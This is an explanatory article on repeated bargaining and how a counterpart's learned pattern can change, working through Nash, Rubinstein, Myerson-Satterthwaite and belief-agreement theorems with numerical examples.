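# Strategy change by counterparts who learn an opponent's pattern in repeated bargaining

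## Repeated bargaining and what it means to learn a counterpart's pattern

Repeated bargaining is negotiation between the same two parties over a series of deals, as when a union and an employer renew a contract every few years or a shop orders from the same wholesaler every week. Unlike a single negotiation, it gives the parties evidence from earlier deals that they can use in later ones. The wholesaler remembers which prices the shop accepted or refused, and can use this record to guess what the shop will accept next time. A pattern is a regularity in one party's past behaviour that the other party, its counterpart, can use to predict its next move. The shop's owner may realise that the wholesaler keeps a record and start ordering with that in mind.

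Predicting a counterpart differs from forecasting rain because the counterpart can react to the prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article uses this difference to separate decision theory from game theory. Decision theory treats outcomes as moves of nature, with likelihoods that are given from outside. In game theory, other deliberating people produce the outcomes, so the likelihood of a move depends on how the person making it reasons, including how she reasons about the person trying to predict her.

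Game theorists study such relationships in two bodies of work, and repeated bargaining falls partly in each. In Wolitzky's (2024) MIT lecture notes, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, repeated-game models are about when players can cooperate to produce more than short-sighted play would yield. Bargaining models are about how players divide what they produce, and how much of it they waste trying to get a bigger share.

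### The parts of a bargaining game

A bargaining game is a formal description of who may make which offers and in what order, and of what each party receives at the end. The surplus is the total gain from an agreement. If a seller can supply an item at no cost and a buyer values it at 10, the surplus is 10, and a price of 7 gives 7 to the seller and 3 to the buyer. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. In Wolitzky's basic model both get zero, but a party with a good alternative would have a better disagreement point and less reason to concede.

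The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one round later is worth now. If rounds are weekly and the discount factor is 0.9, a gain of 6 next week is worth 5.4 today, and a gain of 6 every week, starting this week, is worth 60. The discount factor is usually interpreted as impatience, but it can also represent the chance that the relationship ends. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) explain in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* that a discount factor of 0.9 has exactly the same effect as a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. This interpretation often fits better because parties to a long relationship rarely know how many rounds remain.

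The last ingredient is private information. A party's type is the set of characteristics that it knows and its counterpart does not, such as its valuation, its costs or its stubbornness. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, trace strikes, lawsuits and other costly disputes to private information. When the information that matters for a settlement is private, the parties have to learn about each other before they can find suitable terms, and each has an incentive to misrepresent what the other is trying to learn. For example, a buyer gains if the seller thinks he cares little for the goods. He could claim this even if it were false, so he may have to endure a costly dispute before she believes him.

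### A seller, a buyer and a weekly price

Devanur and colleagues model a fishmonger who offers the same customer one fresh fish each day. The customer's value for a fish is drawn at random once, at the start, and only he knows it. Each day the seller names a price, and the customer accepts or rejects it.

In a simpler version, the seller names a price every week, her costs are zero, and the buyer's private value is either 10 or 4, with equal probability. Assume that the buyer buys when he is indifferent. If there were only one week, the seller would charge 10, which sells only to the high-value buyer but earns 5 on average, while a price of 4 always sells and earns 4. More generally, if the seller puts the probability of the high value at *q*, a price of 10 earns 10*q* on average, so it earns more than a price of 4 whenever *q* is above 0.4.

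Suppose now that the bargaining repeats every week and, at first, that the buyer is straightforward, buying whenever the price is no higher than his value. The seller can then learn his value by charging 7 in the first week, since he accepts if it is 10 and refuses if it is 4. A price of 4 would teach the seller nothing, because both kinds of buyer accept it. *Repeated trade with imperfect information about previous transactions* (Dilmé, 2025) studies a more elaborate model, in which a buyer deals with a succession of sellers who each get only a noisy record of his earlier purchases. There too, the discounted price that every buyer accepts slows the sellers' learning.

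Real buyers are less consistent. Suppose the seller believes that a high-value buyer refuses a price of 7 one week in three, because he is absent-minded or bluffing, while a low-value buyer always refuses it. She can still learn by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising the probability of each type of buyer according to how likely that type was to act as the buyer did. A low-value buyer is three times as likely to refuse, so one refusal lowers the probability of the high value from 1/2 to 1/4. A second lowers it to 1/10, and a third to 1/28, or under 4 per cent. A single acceptance proves that the value is 10.

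All these numbers rest on the seller's assumption about how often a high-value buyer refuses. Look at the matter from his side. If he accepts 7 in the first week he gains 3, and a seller who draws the obvious conclusion charges him 10 ever after, which leaves him nothing. If he refuses, he gains nothing this week, but the seller's probability drops below 0.4, she lowers the price to 4, and he gains 6 every week from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9 that is worth 54 today, against 3 for accepting. Refusing is in fact the better choice at any discount factor above 1/3. And if every high-value buyer refuses, a refusal is equally likely from both types and teaches the seller nothing at all: the correct probability stays at 1/2, however many refusals she collects. (A seller who foresees all this charges the low price in nearly every round of a long but finite relationship, a result that Devanur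 and colleagues credit to Hart and Tirole.)

### Strategy, equilibrium and commitment

In game theory, a strategy is a full plan for what a party does after every possible history, where a history is the sequence of moves so far. This is stricter than the everyday sense of a strategy as a style of play. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) illustrates histories with a tiny game in which one player stays out or goes in, and if she goes in, the other fights or cooperates. Even this game has five histories, including the empty one before anyone has moved.

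The number of possible strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. According to the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, each player has more than two billion strategies in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. A player who responds to her rival's earlier moves can face one situation in the first round, two in the second, then four, eight and sixteen. That makes 31 situations with two possible actions in each, and 2 to the power of 31 is about 2.1 billion. Five rounds of observation cannot narrow down the possibilities much unless the observer already has some idea of which strategies are likely.

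A best response is a strategy that no other strategy improves on, given what the counterpart does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by deviating alone. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that this idea is static, since it identifies stable outcomes but does not explain how the parties reach them. With private types and many rounds, theorists mostly use a stricter version, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each strategy must be a best response from every history onwards and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply after a party does something to which the other side assigned zero probability, and the definition then leaves the belief open. Suppose the seller is certain that the buyer values the good at 10 and that such a buyer always accepts 9, and then he refuses 9. The theory alone does not determine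 what she should conclude, and this is the kind of situation that arises when a party breaks with its pattern.

Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to a strategy in a way that the counterpart can rely on. Devanur and colleagues show what happens without it, using the example of a fishmonger who sells fish on two days to a customer whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best price for a single day is 1/2, so she might plan to charge that on both days. But if the customer refuses on the first day, she will conclude that his value is below 1/2 and cut the price to 1/4. A customer who values the fish at 0.6 can predict this, and he waits because buying only after the cut gains him 0.35, while buying on both days at 1/2 gains him 0.2. Every customer whose value is under 3/4 does the same. If the fishmonger could guarantee a price of 1/2 on the second day, every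 customer with a value above 1/2 would buy on the first. She cannot, because the customer knows that on the second day she will want to use what she has learned. Her equilibrium price on the first day is only 0.3.

### Three kinds of change that look alike

Suppose the weekly buyer pays 7 for three weeks and refuses 7 in the fourth. The refusal breaks the pattern the seller had learned, and the question is what has changed.

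A buyer who pays 7 three times and then refuses until the price comes down may not have changed his strategy. He may have followed that rule from the start, in which case his strategy is fixed but reacts to history. A seller who expected him to keep paying 7 mistook part of the rule for the whole. More data of the same sort would help her, because the rule will produce the same response whenever the same history recurs.

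Or the buyer may have changed his rule on purpose, because he found out that the seller was learning from him. Suppose he hears that she raises the price for customers who never refuse. He then refuses in week four to influence her record of him. More data will not help her in the same way, since he chooses each answer based on what he expects her to infer from it. Changing how she uses the record would help. If she could convince him that this week's answer will not affect next week's price, he would no longer have that reason to refuse.

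The third possibility is that the party itself has changed. The buyer's customers may have left, so that his value really has dropped from 10 to 4. The firm may have a new purchasing manager. Where an AI agent does the buying, the operator may have replaced the model with a newer one that responds differently to the same offers. None of these changes requires any intent to mislead the seller. Her records describe the party as it was before the change, so no promise about how she uses them will bring the old behaviour back.

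Kennan (2001), in *Repeated Bargaining with Persistent Private Information*, models one version of changing circumstances, the last case above. The same buyer and seller negotiate a series of contracts, and the surplus occasionally switches between two levels, so the buyer's private information persists for a while but not permanently. The equilibrium runs in cycles. When an aggressive demand succeeds, the seller learns that the surplus is high and makes another. Old evidence also decays in the weekly example if the buyer's value has a 5 per cent chance of switching each week. A seller who knew that the value was 10 should put the probability that it is 10 at 95 per cent a week later, and at about 67 per cent after ten weeks without fresh evidence. If she knew that it was 4 and has charged 4 since, the probability that it is 10 is back above 40 per cent after sixteen weeks, and a price of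 10 is worth trying again, at least on a straightforward buyer.

The line between a fixed strategy and a deliberate change of strategy is blurry. Formally, a strategy covers every possible history, including those in which the buyer discovers that the seller is learning from him. A buyer with perfect foresight would have planned for that discovery, so he would never change his strategy. Real people and real software do not plan for every history. They follow a manageable rule until they have a reason to drop it. "Deliberate change" is therefore a useful description of what they do, though a theorist could always treat the old and new rules as parts of one larger strategy.

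### Matching pennies, or why a pattern can stop holding

The children's game of matching pennies is a simple example of the difficulty. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin at the same moment. If the sides match, Alice wins Bob's penny; otherwise, he wins hers. Osborne and Rubinstein use it as an example of a game with no equilibrium in fixed choices, because whichever sides the two show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side.

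Suppose Alice wins a penny from Bob when their coins match and loses one when they don't. If Bob shows heads 60 per cent of the time and Alice notices, her best response is to show heads always, which wins her a fifth of a penny per round on average. But this makes her much more predictable than Bob was, and once he sees her pattern he can switch to tails and win every round. The 60 per cent figure described Bob accurately only as long as nobody acted on it. He may even have created the pattern deliberately for her to notice, since twenty rounds of it against her steady heads cost him four pennies on average, and five rounds of tails then win him five.

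Each player can get out of this spiral by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, which guarantees an average of zero against any opponent. But a player who does this also wins nothing, on average, from an opponent who plays badly. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, stress that randomising one's own moves is easy, while recognising that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. If Bob strictly alternates heads and tails, Alice could win every round, but if she only counts frequencies, she will see 50 per cent heads and miss the pattern. She would have to look at pairs of moves, and a more complicated rule would require a longer memory.

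### When it pays to be predictable

Being predictable can only hurt a player in matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, but most negotiations are not like that. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people want to meet at a stadium with three gates, Yellow, Blue and Green, and do not care which gate they meet at. If both choose at random, they meet one time in three, but if one always goes to Yellow and the other has noticed, they meet every time. The pattern continues after it is learned because neither has any reason to depart from it once the other relies on it.

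Bargaining usually falls between these two games, and Osborne and Rubinstein's concert example is closer to it. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 if they go to their own favourite concert together, 1 if they go to the other concert together, and nothing if they go to different concerts. The two equilibria in fixed choices are both going to Bach and both going to Stravinsky. Osborne and Rubinstein interpret these as conventions about who yields, for instance that the younger gives way to the older. In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random, going to their favourite concert two times in three, but they miss each other so often that each averages only 2/3, less than the person who yields gets under either convention. Both therefore gain if one of them becomes predictable. If one is known always to go to their own favourite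 concert, the other's best response is to come along, and the predictable one gains more.

Wolitzky credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that bargaining is fundamentally a struggle to establish this kind of commitment. A buyer who values the good at 10 wants the seller to be sure that he will refuse any price above 5, because then her best price to him is 5 and he keeps half the surplus. But each time he refuses a price of 7, he gives up a gain of 3 that week, and she knows that a buyer with that value would be tempted to accept. Announcing the rule will not convince her. A long run of refusals might, but she could also explain them by supposing that his value is only 4.

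## Two-party bargaining and agreement theorems and what they assume

The best-known theorem about two-party bargaining, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), gives the weekly buyer his half of the surplus without any threats. Nash asked what two rational people should each expect to gain from a chance to bargain. He derived his answer from a few conditions on the agreement and did not model how the parties reach it.

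Later theorists added offers to the models, then private information, then the exchange of beliefs. A counterpart who changes strategy violates only some of the assumptions behind these results.

### Nash's product rule

Nash measures each party's gain in utility, a numerical scale of how strongly the party prefers one outcome to another, and counts a failure to agree as zero for both. He considers the set of all pairs of gains that some agreement could produce, including agreements to settle by lottery. A solution selects one pair from every such set. Nash requires the solution to be efficient, so that no other available agreement is better for both parties. He also requires symmetry, so that both gain equally if the set looks the same from either side, and he takes this to express equal bargaining skill. Under his independence condition, if the parties would choose some agreement from a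 large set, they would still choose it after losing options they had not chosen. The units of utility must not matter, since any positive multiple of a utility scale expresses the same preferences.

The only rule that meets all these conditions picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains, u₁ × u₂. At a price of *p* the weekly seller gains *p* and the buyer gains 10 − *p*, so the product is largest when *p* is 5. If the buyer could gain 4 by dealing with someone else, he would gain only 6 − *p* from this deal, and the price would fall to 3.

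The proof begins by rescaling both utilities so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). Every other available pair then lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, because if one lay above it, some lottery between that pair and (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. The next step is to enclose the whole set in a larger, symmetric set that also stays on or below the line. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution of the larger set. That point is also in the original set, so independence makes it the solution there.

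In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Under Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of their gains, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Jack also handed over his hat, which both value at 2, the total gain would stay at 17 but the product would drop to 42.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, prove that a different set of four reasonable axioms also has a unique solution, which can differ from Nash's. They drop Nash's independence axiom, and their solution gives each party a gain in proportion to the most that party could have gained. Suppose two people divide 10, and a rule caps the first person's share at 5. Nash's solution is still 5 each, since the cap only removes divisions that would not have been chosen. Under Kalai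 and Smorodinsky's solution, the first person gets only 3.33, because the cap halves the most he could gain.

Neither theorem includes strategies, so a counterpart cannot invalidate either one by changing his. He can, however, violate Nash's assumption that each party has full knowledge of the other's preferences by misrepresenting his own. If the weekly buyer convinces the seller that his value is 4, the product rule sets the price at 2 and he gains 8 instead of 5. He can also lie about his attitude to risk. A party who dislikes gambles, with a utility equal to the square root of the money he receives, gets only 3.33 of 10 against a counterpart who is indifferent to risk. If he convinces the counterpart that he is indifferent too, he gets 5. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining*, showed that when the parties divide a single good, each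 does best by claiming to be indifferent to risk, whatever the other claims.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also from 1950, Nash proposed another way to derive a solution, which was to model the negotiation itself as a game. Rubinstein (1982) did this in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two parties divide a surplus of 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both discount the future. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, points out that this looks like a repeated game but formally is not one. The first acceptance ends the game, so the only history that can build up is a list of refused offers.

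The following proof is easier than Rubinstein's own. Rasmusen (2001) credits it to John Sutton and, probably before that, to Avner Shaked and Sutton. Suppose the seller proposes first, and let her discount factor be d₁ and the buyer's d₂. Let M be the largest share the seller can get in any equilibrium in which she proposes first.

1. If the first two offers fail, she proposes again in round three, in exactly the same situation, so she can get at most M there.
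2. In round two she will therefore accept any offer that gives her d₁M, and the buyer can keep at least 1 − d₁M.
3. In round one he will refuse anything worth less than d₂(1 − d₁M), which leaves her at most 1 − d₂(1 − d₁M).

So M can be no larger than 1 − d₂ + d₁d₂M, and rearranging gives M ≤ (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). The same steps applied to the smallest share she can get show that it is no lower than this number. The largest and smallest shares therefore coincide, and the only equilibrium outcome is that she proposes

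(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

for herself and he accepts at once.

With both discount factors at 0.9, her share is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. The buyer gets 0.474, which is what the proposer's share would be worth to him if he refused and took it one round later. If his discount factor were 0.8, her share would rise to 0.714, because he would lose more by waiting. If both factors were 0.99, she would get 0.5025. As the rounds get shorter or the parties more patient, the advantage of going first shrinks toward zero and the split approaches Nash's equal division.

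This result covers strategies that change during the bargaining as well as simple, fixed ones, because M is the largest share over every equilibrium, including those in which offers and answers depend on everything that has happened so far. The buyer can refuse ten times and then become accommodating, or start out friendly and turn hostile, but he still gets no more than 0.474. The seller already knows his value and his patience, so she can work out what he will accept without learning anything from his record.

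The theorem does need the parties' payoffs, patience and rationality to be common knowledge, meaning that each party knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Suppose the seller is unsure whether the buyer's discount factor is 0.9 or 0.8. If the seller knew his type, the patient buyer would get 0.474 and the impatient one 0.286, so the impatient buyer has a reason to refuse offers and pass for patient. His refusals now carry information that he can distort. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, study a party who may have either of two discount factors, a setting with many equilibria. They get back to a single prediction by allowing a small chance that either party is a stubborn type who follows a fixed rule. If both parties have private valuations and both make offers, every offer is also a signal, and Wolitzky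 notes that such models also have many equilibria.

The rationality assumption can fail even when both parties know each other's payoffs. A purchasing manager ordered to always refuse less than half, or a software agent programmed to do so, will refuse a share of 0.474 even though accepting it would be better. If the seller knows the rule, her best response is to offer half at once.

History can matter even when the parties know everything about each other, if they also choose how to act while they disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties play a separate game in every round without agreement, which can produce multiple equilibria. For example, a union bargaining over a new contract can either strike or keep working under the old one. Its choice each week can depend on what the employer offered the week before, and the employer's offers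 can depend on which choice it expects.

### Why a third party destroys uniqueness

Rubinstein's argument fails when a third person must also agree. In Shaked's standard example, three partners with a discount factor of 0.9 take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1, and all three must consent. Suppose they all expect C to get everything. If A proposes equal thirds instead, B refuses, and from then on everyone expects B to get everything. B gains by refusing because the whole surplus next round is worth 0.9 today, more than the third A offered. A gets nothing either way, so A has no reason to propose equal thirds.

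To prevent such a refusal, A would have to offer both B and C more than 0.9, but there is only 1 to divide. The same construction supports any division as long as the discount factor is above 1/2. In a two-party negotiation, the proposer has to satisfy only one person and can always do so by offering slightly more than 0.9. This limits how much expectations can change the outcome, and repeating the argument narrows the range of outcomes to a single division.

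With three parties, a single refusal can redirect the entire surplus even when nobody has private information. A negotiation with two sides may still have three parties, for instance when an insurer has to approve the settlement.

### The same pair and a series of surpluses

In Rubinstein's model, the parties bargain over a single surplus. In Muthoo's (1995) *Bargaining in a Long-Term Relationship with Endogenous Termination*, they start bargaining over a new surplus each time they agree on how to divide the last one. Muthoo finds a unique stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which strategies don't depend on what happened earlier, and investigates whether non-stationary equilibria also exist.

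Rachmilevitch (2017), in *Repeated bargaining*, gives a version that one can work out by hand. A surplus of random size arrives in every period, and chance decides who proposes. If the responder refuses, the two bargain over that surplus by Rubinstein's rules, and any new surplus that arrives in the meantime disappears. In the unique stationary equilibrium they never actually have a dispute. When the surplus is no more than half the average size, the proposer takes all of it. When a surplus of size *m* is larger than that, he takes

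(*m* + *d* × half the average)/(1 + *d*).

If the average surplus is 10 and the discount factor *d* is 0.9, the proposer keeps 7.63 of a surplus of exactly 10, compared with 5.26 if that surplus were the only one. The responder accepts 2.37 because he would also lose his part of the next surplus if he refused. Each party proposes half the time, so the arrangement is fair over time. But anyone who learned a party's pattern from a few deals would see very different behaviour depending on who proposed and how much was at stake.

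Economists have disagreed about how these repeated models relate to Rubinstein's original. Stähler (1996), in *Bargaining in a long-term relationship and the Rubinstein solution*, disputes Muthoo's conclusion that stationary equilibria of the repeated game do not give Rubinstein's split. In one of Muthoo's cases the split does not depend on the discount factors, and Stähler objects that the parties' total payoffs are infinite in that case. Zapal (2018), in *Patience in repeated bargaining*, later found an error in a corollary in Muthoo's 1999 textbook and proved that patience does raise a party's share in repeated bargaining, as in a single negotiation.

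The restriction to stationary strategies matters most for a party whose pattern is being learned. Rubinstein proved that the equilibrium is unique among all strategies, whereas Muthoo and Rachmilevitch prove uniqueness only among strategies that ignore history. Rachmilevitch suspects that his game has no other equilibria but says he has no proof. The Muthoo and Rachmilevitch results do not cover a buyer who refuses this week because of what he paid last week. Dutta (2021), in *Compromise is key in infinitely repeated bargaining with an Evergreen Clause*, partly allows for such behavior. Dutta's parties can reopen an agreement at a cost, and they remember only a limited stretch of the past. The equilibrium is again unique, and in the limit it gives the Nash solution. The parties even reject agreements that give them too much. By contrast, Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation,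 and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, say that theory does not predict the split when memory is unlimited and contracts are enforceable, because a folk theorem shows that patient parties can sustain a wide range of outcomes.

Past bargains can also change how much a party values what is being traded, even when neither party is trying to mislead the other. Muthoo (1999), in *Repeated Bargaining Situations*, describes a buyer whose profit depends on the price she pays for an input. Her profit determines how much she invests in equipment, and her equipment determines how much the input is worth to her next time.

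### Myerson and Satterthwaite: private values on both sides

In the theorems so far, the parties reach an efficient agreement. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that they often cannot when each side's value is private. The theorem assumes that a seller owns one indivisible item, a buyer may want it, and neither is averse to risk. Each knows his or her own value, and the two values are drawn independently from known distributions. Each distribution has positive density throughout an interval, and the two intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure whether a trade would be worthwhile.

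A mechanism is any set of rules that determines, from what the parties say and do, whether they trade and what payment is made. Under the conditions above, no mechanism can make trade happen exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's if each party acts in its own interest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite this impossibility as context for their finding that even the strongest AI negotiating agents leave some gains from trade unrealised.

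"Any mechanism" includes open-ended haggling over many rounds, by a standard argument called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, a mediator could ask each party to report a value and then play the equilibrium strategies for those values on their behalf. Lying to the mediator would amount to playing the strategy of someone with a different value, which in equilibrium never makes a party better off. So if some way of haggling were efficient, a mediator to whom both parties tell the truth would be efficient too. Proving that no such mediator exists therefore proves that no way of haggling is efficient.

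Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer can imitate one whose value is slightly lower, and whenever he trades he gains the difference between their values on top of what that buyer would gain. To keep him honest, his expected gain must grow with his value at a rate equal to his probability of trading. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value *b* trades whenever the seller's value is below *b*, which has probability *b*. His expected gain is then at least *b*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but efficient trade produces an average surplus of only 1/6, so it would require an outside subsidy.

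Without a subsidy, the buyer and seller lose some trades even under the best rule. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a rule in which both name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, each shades the price in their own favour, and they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This equilibrium captures about 84 per cent of the possible surplus, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no mechanism does better with these distributions.

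The theorem needs all of its conditions. If the seller's cost is known to be 0 and the buyer's value is either 4 or 10, the intervals do not overlap, and a price of 4 always produces a trade. The theorem also does not cover cases with only a few possible values. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 or 6 and the buyer's value is 4 or 10, with equal probability. A mediator can set the price at 4 if both report the lower number, at 6 if both report the higher, and at 5 if the seller reports 0 and the buyer 10, and can cancel the trade if the seller reports 6 and the buyer 4. Neither gains by lying, and every worthwhile trade takes place.

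The theorem allows for a counterpart who changes strategy, because it covers every equilibrium, including those in which the parties bluff, delay or reverse course. It does not apply to parties who always state their true values. Two such parties who split the difference would complete every worthwhile trade, until one of them noticed that he could get a better price by misstating his value.

In practice, the surplus is often lost through delay. Cramton (1984) models a seller who makes repeated offers when both sides have private values. A seller with a low value expects a large gain and wants to settle quickly, so a seller with a high value can prove it by making offers that delay the deal. The more the parties lose by waiting, the faster they reveal their private information.

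Repetition can weaken this result. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, consider parties who face many trades, with an independent value each time. If the buyer's value is high in half of the trades on average, the rules require him to report a high value in exactly half of them. He can still choose where to lie, but his number of low reports is fixed, so he does best to use them where his value really is low. The loss shrinks towards zero as the number of trades grows. This does not help with the fishmonger's customer, because his value never changes and all his reports depend on that one value.

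### Agreement about beliefs

A separate group of theorems concerns agreement about facts. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considers two people with a common prior, meaning they assigned the same probabilities before either received private information. If the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if each has seen different evidence.

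If Alice and Bob share a prior, it cannot be common knowledge that her probability for an event is 0.7 and his is 0.5. If it were, Alice's probability would be 0.7 in every situation their common knowledge leaves open, so averaging over those situations with the shared prior would give 0.7. Bob's probability would be 0.5 in all the same situations, so the same average would also have to be 0.5, which is a contradiction.

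*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that if each party has finitely many possible pieces of information and they take turns announcing their current probabilities, they agree after finitely many rounds. In a version of the paper's example, a number is drawn at random from 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob each announce the probability that it is 3 or 4. Alice learns whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. The number is 1.

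Alice announces 1/3, from which Bob learns only that the number is not 7, 8 or 9. He already knew that, so he announces 1/2. Alice now knows that he is looking at 1–4, but her estimate is still 1/3, and she announces it again. If she had been looking at 4–6, she would have concluded that the number was 4 and announced 1. Bob can therefore rule out 4, and he changes his estimate to 1/3.

Two parties can agree without pooling what they know. If Alice sees one of two tossed coins and Bob sees the other, both put the probability that the coins match at 1/2. They therefore agree immediately, although they could have found out whether the coins match by sharing what they saw.

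The theorem also has little to do with agreement on terms. Bill and Jack agree on the facts, yet each would still like the other to hand over more. Beliefs do affect terms when the price depends on an estimate, such as the chance that a lawsuit succeeds. But the parties then have a reason to misreport their estimates, and the theorem requires truthful announcements as well as a common prior. Suppose Bob will pay Alice more the more likely he thinks the event is. If she says 1 instead of 1/3 in her second announcement, Bob will wrongly conclude with certainty that the number is 4. If he knows about her incentive, he will stop believing her, and the exchange is no longer guaranteed to bring their beliefs together.

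### From a common prior to calibration

A finite number of rounds could still be very large. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, shows that the number of messages need not depend on how much information the parties have. Two parties with a common prior can agree to within ε, except with probability δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is about 1,000 times a constant. This bound holds because, as long as the parties still disagree noticeably, the next message improves the listener's expected accuracy by some minimum amount, and accuracy can improve only so far.

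Few real negotiators share a prior, and nobody could check if they did. Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the common prior with a condition on the parties' record. Each day the two exchange forecasts of some quantity until they agree, and then they see the outcome. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which he forecast a 70 per cent chance. They require each party's forecasts to be calibrated even among only the days when the counterpart had just made a particular forecast. Parties who meet this condition agree about as quickly as Aaronson's do. They need no prior, and the outcomes need not follow any stable distribution.

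The calibration condition is useful when circumstances change, since a party whose situation changes after day 500 still meets the theorem's conditions if its forecasts stay calibrated. It also makes dishonesty partly visible, because a counterpart who exaggerates every day will soon have a record that does not match the outcomes.

A patient deceiver can get around this by being honest on 990 days and adding 50 percentage points to his forecast on the ten days when the most money is at stake. His average error is then only half a percentage point a day. The theorem allows disagreement on a small fraction of days and weights all days equally, so it guarantees nothing about those ten. A party can also withhold information by repeating the counterpart's last forecast. If the counterpart is calibrated, the repeated forecast is too, and the two agree immediately. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025),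 by Collina, Goel, Gupta, Roth and two others, addresses the related problem of accuracy. Its final forecasts are competitive with a set of rules that could use both parties' data, but each side has to learn from its own data and use its forecasts to pass on what it learns, which a strategic negotiator may prefer not to do.

### What each kind of change does to the theorems

The table applies the three possible explanations for the weekly buyer's sudden refusal of 7 to each theorem in turn.

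| Theorem | Main assumptions | Fixed rule that reacts to history | Deliberate change to influence the learner | Real change in the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule (Nash) | Known preferences and disagreement point; equal bargaining skill | No effect, since only payoffs count | No effect if preferences are known; if they are private, lying about them shifts the split | New split if both know of the change; otherwise the assumption fails |
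| Alternating offers (Rubinstein) | Two parties; common knowledge of payoffs, patience and rationality | Allowed, if the rule is a best response | Gains nothing while common knowledge holds | New split if both know of the change; if it is private, there may be many equilibria |
| Series of surpluses (Muthoo; Rachmilevitch) | Known payoffs; strategies that ignore history | Excluded by assumption | Excluded by assumption | Random surplus sizes allowed if both see them; private changes not covered |
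| Impossibility of efficient trade (Myerson and Satterthwaite) | One trade; independent private values with positive density on overlapping intervals | Holds in every equilibrium | Holds in every equilibrium | Fresh values in many linked trades can nearly remove the loss |
| Agreement on beliefs (Aumann; Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis) | Common prior; truthful announcements; a fixed fact | Holds if the rule is to report truthfully | Fails | Fails if the fact changes during the exchange |
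| Agreement through calibration (Collina and colleagues) | Both parties' forecasts match outcomes over many days | Holds for any calibrated rule | Frequent lies break the condition; rare lies on important days may not | Holds if forecasts stay calibrated |

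## Hiding private information from a counterpart who learns

The weekly buyer who refuses a price of 7 so that he will be charged 4 later is an example of the ratchet effect, in which a party with a favourable type hides it because revealing it would bring tougher terms. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories so as not to look too productive. The weekly buyer's case is simple enough to calculate how much he gains by hiding and how much the seller loses.

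### Two rounds

As before, the buyer's value is 10 or 4 with equal probability and the seller has no costs. Now suppose they meet only twice, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and the seller cannot commit to her second price.

In the second round the buyer no longer has a reason to hide his value, so he buys at any price up to it. If the seller knows his value, she charges exactly that. A high-value buyer who reveals himself in the first round therefore gains nothing in the second. If he refuses and she takes him for a low-value buyer, she charges 4 and he gains 6, which is worth 5.4 in the first round. He will reveal himself only if the first purchase gains him at least 5.4, so the first price can be at most 4.6. That price separates the two types, because a low-value buyer would lose 0.6 by accepting it and could not recover the loss later, so he refuses.

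The seller then gets 4.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.6 from a high-value buyer and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from a low-value buyer, so she expects 8.6. If she instead charges 4 in the first round, which both types accept, and 10 in the second, she expects 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5.

The seller does badly if she asks for more than 4.6 at the start. High-value buyers cannot all accept, because any one of them would do better by refusing and paying 4 later. They cannot all refuse either, because a refusal would then carry no information, the seller would charge 10 next, and refusing would gain them nothing. In equilibrium a high-value buyer accepts one time in three. After a refusal, the seller therefore believes the buyer is high-value with probability exactly 0.4, which makes her indifferent between charging 10 and 4. Even with a first price of 10, she expects to earn only about 6.17.

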